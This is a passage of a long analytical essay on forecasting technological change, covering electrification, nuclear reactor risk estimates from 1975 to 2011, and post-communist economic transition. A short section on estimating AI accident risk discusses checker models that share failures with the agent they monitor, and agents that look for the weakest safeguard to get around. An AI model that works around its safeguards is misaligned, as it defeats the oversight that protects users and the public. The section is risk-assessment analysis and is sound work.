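Engineers at the time foresaw much of this. A speaker in 1895 expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials, and by 1904 most observers believed that individual motors would eventually drive nearly all large tools. They predicted the kind and direction of change well, but found the timing harder. One enthusiast in 1904 expected even very small machines to have their own motors "soon", but a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. No one could follow the reorganisation as it happened. The census counted horsepower, but nobody collected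 comprehensive figures on how factories distributed it, and Kendrick published his productivity estimates only in 1961.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of such a delay may come from the way statisticians measure output. When a firm buys a machine, the national accounts record an investment. When its employees spend months working out how to use the machine, the accounts record their wages but not the knowledge they produce. David (2000) pointed this out for computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. In the model Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) built in *The Productivity J-Curve*, official figures understate productivity growth while firms are making these hidden investments and overstate it later, when the investments pay off. The dip and later rise look like a letter J on a graph.

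Suppose a firm has 100 workers and each makes one chair a day. For a year, 10 of them reorganise the workshop while the other 90 keep making chairs. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, from 1 chair a day to 0.9. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, and if that is worth the ten chairs a day it gave up, true productivity has not changed. The next year all 100 workers make chairs again, and the new layout lets each of them make 1.2 a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2, although the firm makes only 20% more chairs than at the start. If the new layout lasts five years, a fifth of the chairs given up, or two a day, should be subtracted from each year's output, which leaves a true gain of 18%.

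Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017 when hidden investment in computer hardware and software is included. In the 2018 version of the paper, they also looked for an effect from AI and found a small but growing one.

The J-curve makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. A firm whose reorganisation will succeed and a firm that is wasting its money can both show falling output at first. David, who expected computers to raise productivity eventually, warned that firms would put some resources into "blind alleys" and that a gain was not guaranteed.

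The dip can also be a real loss. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected data with the Census Bureau on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that brought AI into production became less productive at first, which the economists attribute to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". Half-finished goods piled up, and firms bought robots and shed workers. In the chair example, it is as if some of the 90 remaining workers had slowed down too. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. A firm deciding whether to adopt AI can't know that it will get through them, so the average gain among those that did is too optimistic a forecast. The data also predate ChatGPT and concern industrial uses of AI, so the dip in an office could be shorter or longer.

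### AI as a "normal" technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this history to AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Adaptation is slow even when invention is fast. Narayanan used the electrified factory as an example when he discussed the essay with the publisher Tim O'Reilly.

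Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when researchers invent it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has time to adapt and should focus on deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they add that this holds even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because many of the limits on their power lie outside the technology. For example, an AI system can't approve itself as a medical device.

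They also reject user counts as evidence of fast change, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan told a World Bank conference that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are one or two years old, and use has grown since.

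The thesis is a forecast of the direction of change, with only an approximate date. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to forecast the details, and call the social effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess". As evidence, they cite a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what 2026 would look like. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong.

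### Where AI may differ from electricity

To electrify, a manufacturer had to buy motors and often put up a new building, while anyone with a web browser can start using AI. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2025) gives this ease of access as one reason for AI's rapid spread, and estimates that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. One cause of delay does apply less to AI, since manufacturers waited for old plants to wear out and an insurance office has much less equipment to write off. But attaching a motor to the old shafts was also comparatively easy, and it brought little gain because the rest of the factory stayed the same. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings has made a similar change.

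Individuals can also adopt AI before their employers do, whereas a machinist could not bring a motor to work and attach it to the factory's shafts. This speeds up adoption and lets millions of people look for uses at once, but it does less for reorganisation. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, distinguishes adoption, in which people choose to use a product, from diffusion, in which organisations' processes and structures change, along with laws and norms. An employee who uses AI to write a report in half the time usually can't abolish the three approvals it needs.

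The objection that is hardest to answer from the history of electrification is that AI may help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner the argument that sufficiently capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own introduction. A motor could not redesign a factory, so Detroit Edison had to offer engineers. OpenAI likewise uses its own engineers to help customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere. If AI systems could do that work, firms would no longer have to wait for scarce expertise.

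They would still have to wait for regulators, insurers and courts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and the training of doctors. Both periods are much shorter than forty years, but they measure how long a tool takes to be adopted, not how long a hospital takes to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

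*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies. Electrification supports this point, since anyone who extended the productivity trend of 1899–1919 into the 1920s would have missed that decade's surge.

### Adoption and reorganisation in 2026

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The share is lower among businesses, at a quarter, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though it exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms. The two surveys are consistent because a count of businesses gives small and large firms equal weight, and *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille'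 in America* (2025) found that larger firms were considerably more likely to use AI.

Although AI use has grown, *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This could be because most firms are still at the stage of the factories that used electric motors to turn their old shafts, because AI is only modestly useful to most firms, or because competition passes the savings on to customers. The share of companies reporting any effect also does not show whether the effects are getting larger.

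Researchers could get better evidence by measuring reorganisation directly, for instance by asking firms whether they have removed approval steps, merged departments or rewritten job descriptions because of AI. McElheran and colleagues did something similar for factories when they tracked unfinished goods and robot purchases. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI miss this information, just as the census a century ago counted motors but did not record what manufacturers did with them.

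Even if reorganisation takes decades, the time to adapt that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies only to effects that depend on reorganisation. The gap in entry-level hiring, if AI caused it, opened within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the popularity of AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. Effects like these require only that individuals use a product, so the forty years that factories took to electrify cannot tell us how quickly such effects can appear.

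## Forecasting accidents at nuclear power stations, 1975–2011

By 1975 about 50 commercial nuclear power stations were operating in the United States, and none had had an accident that released much radioactivity. American stations had accumulated about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a melted core. That record could not show that meltdowns were very rare, because at the 95% confidence level it ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Ricardo and the electrical engineers had forecast changes that were already under way, but nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of something that had never happened at these stations.

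An official study in 1957 had relied on expert opinion. It considered a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around a reactor. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts who were polled put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

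### How the Reactor Safety Study built its estimate

In 1972 the Commission began a project to calculate the risk. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulating reactors, published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400. The study covers the two water-cooled designs used in American power stations.

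A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. If nothing removes this heat, the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team therefore looked for ways that cooling could fail. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to causes for which engineers have data, such as stuck valves and maintenance mistakes.

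The study's example of a fault tree is the electricity supply to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current to drive the equipment and direct current to control it, so losing either disables them. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Alternating current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators on the site, so it fails only if both sources do. If the grid fails with probability 0.02 and the generators with probability 0.05, and the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

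Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees. The table shows one important branch for a pressurised-water reactor, the more common of the two designs.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The station loses power from the grid | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| The back-up water supply to the steam generators fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour | 0.2 | 0.000006 |

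This comes to about 1 in 170,000 per reactor-year. The middle figure needed the most care because the back-up water supply is almost four times as likely to fail in a power cut as when the grid is working, when the probability is only 0.00004. In a power cut, some of its pumps depend on the diesel generators, and in the design under study two reactors shared one of these generators. An engineer who treated the power cut and the water supply failure as independent would have underestimated the probability of this kind of meltdown by a factor of almost four. Failures that share a source in this way are called common-cause failures.

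The team added up the probabilities of the branches and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data. It concluded that an accident at one of these 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

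### The Lewis review

The study was controversial, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its margin of error.

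They found mistakes that pushed the estimate in both directions. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate, which probably made the estimate too low. The team had also pushed it up by giving no credit for people's ability to improvise, which had helped to save the Browns Ferry station in Alabama during a cable fire in 1975. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can prove that a tree is complete. They still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially for finding weak points. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with much confidence that the meltdown rate was far below the limit that experience alone could establish.

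EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, had a higher opinion of the estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The NRC (1979) sided with Lewis in a policy statement on January 18, 1979. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission's conclusion that it did not regard the estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

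### The record to 2011

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held. In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test with safety systems switched off. The reactor's design made it unstable at low power, and a power surge blew it apart. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima plant in Japan. A tsunami then flooded most of the diesel generators, and three cores melted.

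The observed rate of such accidents depends on what counts as an accident. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011, including a little-known accident near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967. It leaves out military and experimental reactors and treats Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused all three melts. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a core. The table compares their results with those of some other counting methods.

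| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1975 | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| The three famous accidents | 3 | 14,766 | 1 in 4,900 |
| The same and Dumfries (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| The same, with three melts at Fukushima | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 |
| American power reactors only | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Any core damage, to 2021 (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

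By Rose and Sweeting's count, meltdowns were more than five times as frequent as forecast. With only four events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, but it still excludes the forecast of 1 in 20,000. If the forecast had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of four or more meltdowns by 2011 would have been less than 1%.

Rasmussen's team did not study the designs used at Chernobyl and the Scottish station, so its forecast did not cover every reactor in the world. Counting only American reactors gives a fairer but much weaker test. At the forecast rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, they had a 17% chance of at least one by 2011, so Three Mile Island by itself hardly refutes the forecast. The study also covered Fukushima's type of reactor, though not its location. Counting Three Mile Island and Fukushima as two accidents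 in all 14,766 reactor-years gives a rate of 1 in 7,400. The true rate for water-cooled reactors is higher because some of those years belong to other designs. The forecast was therefore probably too low, by a factor of perhaps three to five.

It is also hard to say how quickly the industry improved. Engineers learned about reactor safety from accidents. After Three Mile Island, for example, stations got control-room simulators modelled on their own plant. Rose and Sweeting looked for the effect of such learning in two lists of lesser accidents. They found none in a list from the Guardian newspaper. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the annual rate fell from 0.010 accidents per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while operating experience grew about 150-fold. But the longer list contains 54 American accidents, when the rate in other countries would imply about 15.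 Either American reactors were more dangerous or Americans reported more of their accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects reports from governments but keeps them public for only 12 months.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked at cost instead. They assembled 174 accidents and analysed those that cost more than $20 million. These became less frequent, especially after Chernobyl, and levelled off at 2 or 3 a year per 1,000 reactors. The typical accident also became cheaper after Three Mile Island, but the worst ones did not. For accidents since 1980, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars, given that it exceeds 20 million, is about

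(*x*/20)^−0.55.

Losses ten times as large are still 28% as frequent. Because frequency falls so slowly as losses grow, a few disasters make up most of the total cost, and Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. An industry can have fewer and milder accidents for decades without becoming much safer overall.

Forecasts from so few disasters are unstable. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used ten more accidents and estimated that it would take 65 to 150 years to reach the same odds.

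### What the study got right and wrong

Rasmussen's team was good at forecasting what kinds of accident would happen. It found that small leaks, power cuts and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk from pressurised-water reactors than the textbook disaster, the rupture of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to match. The accident at Three Mile Island began much like a small leak and got worse because of operators' mistakes, and the one at Fukushima resulted from a long power cut.

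The study was also useful before any of this happened. It identified a pair of valves whose joint failure would let radioactivity bypass the containment, and calculated that testing them monthly would make that failure about 20 times less likely. By the time of the Lewis review, the problem had been dealt with at the reactors concerned. The value of this finding did not depend on the study's total of 1 in 20,000 being right.

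The team also correctly expected accidents per reactor to become rarer with experience. Its estimates of how often accidents would happen were much less reliable, as its treatment of earthquakes shows. A core melt generally required two safety systems to fail, and the smallest earthquake in the calculation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging each one. Both would fail in one in a million such earthquakes if the damage was independent, but in one in 1,000 if whatever broke one system always broke the other. The team had no data to decide between these figures, so it used their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000. It concluded that earthquakes would cause a meltdown about once in 10 million reactor-years and could be ignored. The guess about shared causes could change this part of the estimate by up to a factor of 1,000.

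At Fukushima, the shared cause of the failures was a wave about 14 metres high. The station's owner had planned for one of about 6 metres. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study dealt with American sites and made no estimate for that coast. But it treated floods similarly, relying on the rule that a reactor must withstand the largest flood its designers think possible. This approach leaves out the chance that the designers are wrong. That chance varies from site to site and is hard to detect in an average over 100 reactors.

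Operators were difficult to model for another reason. A fault tree can include the chance that someone forgets to open a valve. It is much harder to list everything people might do when they have misunderstood what is happening, as at Three Mile Island, or to allow for the repairs they might improvise.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even with better calculation and training, serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, in which one step follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a timetable mistake leaves a lecture hall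 empty, somebody can correct it the next day. A reactor has both properties. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed.

Perrow thought that the usual remedies could make things worse. Each new safety device adds parts that can interact. Staff in a complex system need the freedom to work out what is going on, but tight coupling requires them to carry out a drilled response at once, and he did not think one organisation could manage both.

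Perrow's theory predicts a kind of accident but not how often it will happen. He calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, however rare they are. This makes the theory hard to test. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, took their results as support for Perrow, but meltdowns would also have been more frequent than forecast if engineers had merely underestimated tsunamis. Fukushima in particular can be explained without the theory, since a tsunami flooding the generators is a straightforward cause.

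A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at an electricity company with a nuclear station. On the carriers, crews trained constantly and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Authority followed rank in quiet periods but passed to whoever knew most about the problem when things got busy. If this is right, Perrow's dilemma is less severe than he thought, because an organisation can be centralised at one time and decentralised at another.

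The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already succeeded, and a few years of fieldwork cannot reveal a disaster that happens once in several thousand years. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, reached conclusions closer to Perrow's. In the cost data that Wheatley and colleagues collected, the fall in accident frequency is consistent with organisations learning to be reliable, but very large losses persisted, as Perrow would expect.

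### Estimating the risk of AI accidents

Event and fault trees can be useful for AI wherever several safeguards must all fail before a mistake causes harm. Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and a second AI system that checks its actions misses 1 harmful action in 100. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if the developer built the checker from the same model as the agent, the checker may make the same mistakes. In the worst case it misses every harmful action, and harm gets through once in 1,000 tasks. A safety estimate that multiplies such failure rates is worth little unless the developer has measured how often the two systems fail together. Shared causes of failure also affect more systems in AI than in nuclear power, because millions of people may be using copies of one model, whereas a cracked pipe affects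 one reactor.

AI developers have far more experience to draw on than Rasmussen had, at least for common failures. With a billion users, something that goes wrong once in a million conversations will happen many times a day. For a catastrophe that has never happened, developers have roughly as little experience as nuclear engineers had in 1975. If a few events cause most of the damage from AI, as they have with nuclear power, counting minor incidents will not be enough to estimate the risk. The counts also depend on reporting, as the 54 American accidents show. This is a good reason for the common definition of an AI incident that Bengio asked for at the UN.

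Other parts of the method are hard to apply to AI. Physicists can calculate how much heat a core produces and when it will melt, and Rasmussen's team could take failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries. Nobody has such figures for the components of a neural network, which researchers only partly understand. Reactors also keep much the same design for decades, so one year's experience is relevant to the next, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

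Some nuclear experts thought that reactors changed too much for statistics to apply, since engineers altered them after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues replied that insurers find stable patterns among customers who also learn from their accidents. That reply is weaker for AI, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Developers could test whether it applies to AI by checking how well the rate of common failures in one model predicts the rate in the next. If the prediction is poor for common failures, there is little reason to trust an estimated rate for rare ones.

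An AI agent also differs from a reactor in having aims. A reactor's valves fail for reasons unrelated to whether anyone is watching them. An agent pursuing a task may look for a way around an obstacle. If the obstacle is a safeguard, the agent will tend to find the weakest safeguard. Rasmussen's team left deliberate human acts out of its calculation. An agent that works around its safeguards is more like a saboteur than a stuck valve, so a tree built from random failures would underestimate the risk.

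Perrow's two properties are easier to apply, because they require no failure rates. An agent that can send email and spend money without delay is tightly coupled to the people and systems it deals with, as automated trading programs are to one another. Developers can loosen this coupling by adding a spending limit, a waiting period or a person who must approve certain actions, whereas physics sets how fast a reactor core heats up. They will find it harder to copy aircraft carriers, whose crews practise for years on equipment that hardly changes.

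## The change from planned to market economies after 1989

Between 1989 and 1991, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and some 25 countries began replacing central planning with markets. Planners had decided what each factory made, who received it and at what price, and the state had owned nearly every large firm. The former communist countries rewrote these basic rules within a few years, much faster than looms and motors had changed Britain and America. Poland, for example, freed most of its prices in January 1990.

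Economists had little to guide them. In *Stabilization and Reform in Eastern Europe*, Bruno (1994) wrote that reform of this scope and speed had no precedent in a command economy. In *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, Roland (2001) recalled that no theory of transition existed when the Berlin Wall fell. David Lipton, who worked on Poland's reforms and later became a senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says in his foreword to *25 Years of Transition* (Roaf, Atoyan and colleagues, 2014) that neither modern macroeconomics nor the IMF's own past offered much guidance.

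### Rapid and gradual reform

Poland in 1990 and Russia in 1992 chose rapid reform, or "shock therapy". They planned to free prices and trade, stop inflation by restricting money and credit, and sell off state firms. Supporters of this approach argued that Western market economies plainly worked better, so copying them was sure to bring a gain. They also thought half-measures were dangerous, because a manager who could buy oil at the low state price and sell it at the market price would fight to keep the state price low. They expected popular goodwill towards a new government to fade, so they thought reformers should use it to make the changes irreversible.

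Gradualists doubted that anyone knew which features of Western economies made them work, or how to transplant them. Like van de Poel, they took from Karl Popper a preference for small steps that a government can reverse. They also wanted to begin with reforms that benefited most people, so that voters or officials would support the harder ones. Roland, who sides with the gradualists, admits that he compares the rapid reformers' views of 1990 with a version of gradualism refined over the following ten years.

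China, which began its reforms in 1978, is the gradualists' main example. It first broke up the collective farms, which made most of the population better off. It then partly freed industrial prices through a dual-track system. Suppose the plan requires a steelworks to deliver 100 tonnes to a tractor factory at 50 yuan a tonne, while other buyers would pay 80. If the government frees all prices at once, the steelworks can sell everything at 80 and the tractor factory may have to close. Under the dual-track system, the steelworks must still deliver its 100 tonnes at 50, but it can sell anything extra at the market price. If an extra tonne costs 70 yuan to make, the steelworks earns 10 by selling it, and the tractor factory gets the same steel as before.

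Output therefore grows in response to market prices without falling below the plan. But the system needs a government that can enforce deliveries, because the steelworks would gain 30 yuan on every tonne it diverted to the market. Roland finds it surprising that no academic economist proposed a dual-track system for Eastern Europe, and that economists took several years to see its advantages.

The labels "rapid" and "gradual" are rough. Poland freed its prices quickly but privatised its large firms slowly, whereas Russia did both quickly. Hungary had been reforming for twenty years and had freed about 80% of its consumer prices by 1990.

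### What forecasters expected and what happened

Bruno compared the forecasts in IMF-supported programmes with the results. The table shows changes in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, and the IMF staff's rough estimate of how much of each fall came from lost exports.

| Country and year | Forecast | Actual | Part due to lost exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1990 | −5% | −12% | – |
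| Poland, 1991 | +3% | −8% | −4 points |
| Czechoslovakia, 1991 | −5% | −16% | −9 points |
| Hungary, 1991 | −3% | −8% | −8 points |
| Bulgaria, 1991 | −11% | −23% | −16 points |

Where the IMF programmes forecast a fall, the actual fall was two to three times as large. People involved in the planning told Bruno that the figure of −5% for Poland was arbitrary. According to Grzegorz Kolodko, a critic of the Polish government's own programme who later became finance minister, that programme assumed a smaller fall of 3.1%, 400,000 unemployed and a one-year recession.

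The forecasts for 1991 are more surprising, because forecasters already had Poland's result for 1990. They still gave Czechoslovakia the same −5% that had been wrong for Poland. The collapse of Comecon, the communist countries' trading bloc, partly excuses them. From 1991 the Soviet Union wanted payment in hard currency at world prices, and its neighbours lost much of their export market. Bruno treats this as an outside shock. But Roland points out that the Soviet government had announced the change in 1990, after Poland and Czechoslovakia asked to leave the old arrangements, so forecasters could have allowed for it. The change also came too late to explain Poland's result for 1990.

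Inflation forecasts were equally poor where prices changed most. The Polish programme's forecast for 1990 was a 94% rise in prices, but they rose by 249%. In Hungary, where most prices were already free, the forecast for 1991 was 31% and the result was 32%.

Fischer and Sahay (2000), in *The Transition Economies After Ten Years*, recall that most people expected output to fall at first and then grow. Over the decade this general pattern held, and by 1998 more than 20 of the 25 economies were growing. But the fall was surprisingly large, averaging 28% in Central and Eastern Europe, 43% in the Baltic states and 54% in the rest of the former Soviet Union. In 1998 only Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia produced more than before the transition.

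The length of the recession varied just as much. Dolinskaya (2002), an IMF economist, gives a fall in output of 14% over two years for Poland, 58% over six years for Ukraine, and 40% for Russia between 1991 and 1997. These official figures probably exaggerate the losses. Anders Åslund, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2000), argued that the real decline was much smaller everywhere and that the Soviet economy had been weaker than people realised. Statisticians also missed many new private firms. Fischer and Sahay accept that the data are poor but find the same differences between groups of countries when they use estimates that include unrecorded business.

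Russia provides the clearest example of a forecast with specific dates. On October 28, 1991, President Boris Yeltsin told Russians that they would suffer for about six months, that prices would then fall, and that the economy would stabilise by the autumn of 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once More, Yeltsin Puts Himself in Line of Fire* (1991). His adviser Yevgeny Yasin immediately doubted this. He expected prices to triple or quadruple, or to rise tenfold if things went badly, and he expected more pain than in Poland because reform was overdue and production was already falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Tells Radical Plan for Economy* (1991).

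Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, more than in Yasin's worst case, though he was right about the comparison with Poland. Eight months into the reforms, *Prospects for Russia's Economic Reforms* (Lipton and Sachs, 1992) reported that central planning had almost ceased and that new businesses were developing rapidly. But in October, when the economy was supposed to be stable, Yeltsin publicly rebuked his free-market advisers and promised to correct their mistakes (Higgins, 1992, *Yeltsin pledges to ease reforms*), and output kept falling for another five years.

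### Why some countries did so much worse

The fight against inflation probably explains part of Poland's recession, because high interest rates and scarce credit depress production. Economists at first blamed the fall in output on this fight, but Russia's output fell even though it failed to control inflation, so they had to look for other causes.

One effect of the change was that supply links broke. Suppose a tractor factory needs parts from ten suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of getting a better offer once it is free to choose its customers. The chance that all ten stay is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A supplier that leaves gains a little, but the factory cannot build tractors without its part, and the other nine suppliers lose a customer. The factory could try to outbid the rival offer, but it does not know which supplier has one, and every supplier has a reason to claim one. In an established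 market, the factory would find a replacement. But planners had often built only one producer of each part, and the wholesalers and business contacts through which firms find new partners did not yet exist.

Roland also emphasises institutions. Russia passed many good commercial laws, some with the help of prominent foreign scholars, but the courts and police did not enforce them reliably. Racketeers collected debts and protection money instead. The order of the reforms made this worse. To prevent a return to communism, the government privatised large firms quickly, before it had built working tax offices and courts. The new owners, known as oligarchs, became powerful enough to block later reform of both.

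Central Europe, unlike Russia, had the prospect of joining the European Union. People there therefore knew roughly which laws were coming, and governments had a strong reason not to reverse the reforms.

Defenders of rapid reform read the record differently. Fischer and Sahay found that countries which reformed faster recovered sooner and grew more, and Roaf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for free markets, adds that rapid reformers had shorter recessions. The correlation is real but hard to interpret, and speed by itself explains less than either side once thought. The fast reformers were mostly the countries nearest to Western Europe that had spent the least time under communism, both advantages in themselves. Governments also find it easier to continue reforming when the economy is recovering. Uzbekistan reformed little and had one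 of the milder recessions, while Vietnam freed most of its prices at once in 1989 and had none.

China also had mass layoffs when the government began to deal with loss-making state firms in the 1990s. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector by the end of 1999, and half of the 300,000 industrial workers in one district of Shenyang were laid off. Gradual reform had mainly postponed the shock for these people, although the rest of the economy was growing fast by then.

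### Deaths in Russia and the dispute over privatisation

The worst effect of the transition in Russia was on men's health. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality*, a study of twelve countries, reports that the premature death rate among Russian men rose 68%, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. Researchers estimate that the former Soviet states had 7 million extra premature deaths between 1990 and 1995, including 4 million in Russia. Roland's 2001 list of the transition's surprises does not mention deaths.

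Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed part of the rise in deaths on mass privatisation, which they defined as transferring at least a quarter of a country's large state firms to private owners within two years. They compared death rates among working-age men across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. KHPG's *Privatisation raised death rate* reports that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% increase in deaths and a 56% increase in unemployment. Stuckler and his colleagues thought unemployment was the main link between privatisation and the deaths. Countries with strong social networks suffered less.

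Other economists soon disputed this. *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010) re-examined the same data and concluded that the claim did not hold up. John Earle replied in the Lancet, which had published the original study, with *Mass Privatisation and Mortality* (2009). He and his colleagues had followed individual firms through privatisation and found little effect on employment, which casts doubt on the idea that privatisation raised mortality through unemployment.

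The main rival explanation is alcohol. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales, and premature deaths among men dropped sharply in all the Soviet republics in the twelve-country study. Death rates began to rise again in the late 1980s, before mass privatisation. On this view, the campaign delayed the deaths of many heavy drinkers by a few years, and some of them died in the early 1990s instead. *Preventable mortality in the Russian Federation* cites earlier research that identified drinking as the chief cause of the rise.

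Both explanations could be partly true, because men who lose their jobs may drink more. *Mortality in Transition*, the plan for a later research project, explains why earlier studies could not settle the question. Some had data on individuals and others on national policy, but none could link a policy to a particular man's drinking and death.

Comparing some 25 countries only partly helped to separate the possible causes of the rise in deaths, because many of them occurred together. The countries where deaths rose most had nearly all belonged to the Soviet Union. They shared Gorbachev's alcohol campaign, the loss of trade and the weakening of the state, and several also privatised quickly. The Czech Republic privatised quickly and lost much of its trade without a comparable rise in deaths, but it had not gone through the alcohol campaign and its government did not collapse.

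A better comparison is between towns in the same country. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (2017) compared Russian towns that each depended on one industry, using interviews with residents about relatives who had died. Working-age men died at a rate about 13% higher in towns that privatised quickly than in those that privatised slowly. This comes closer to a natural experiment, though the pace of privatisation was not assigned at random. Even if fast privatisation caused all of that difference, it would account for only a modest part of the 68% rise in mortality.

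### How good the forecasts were

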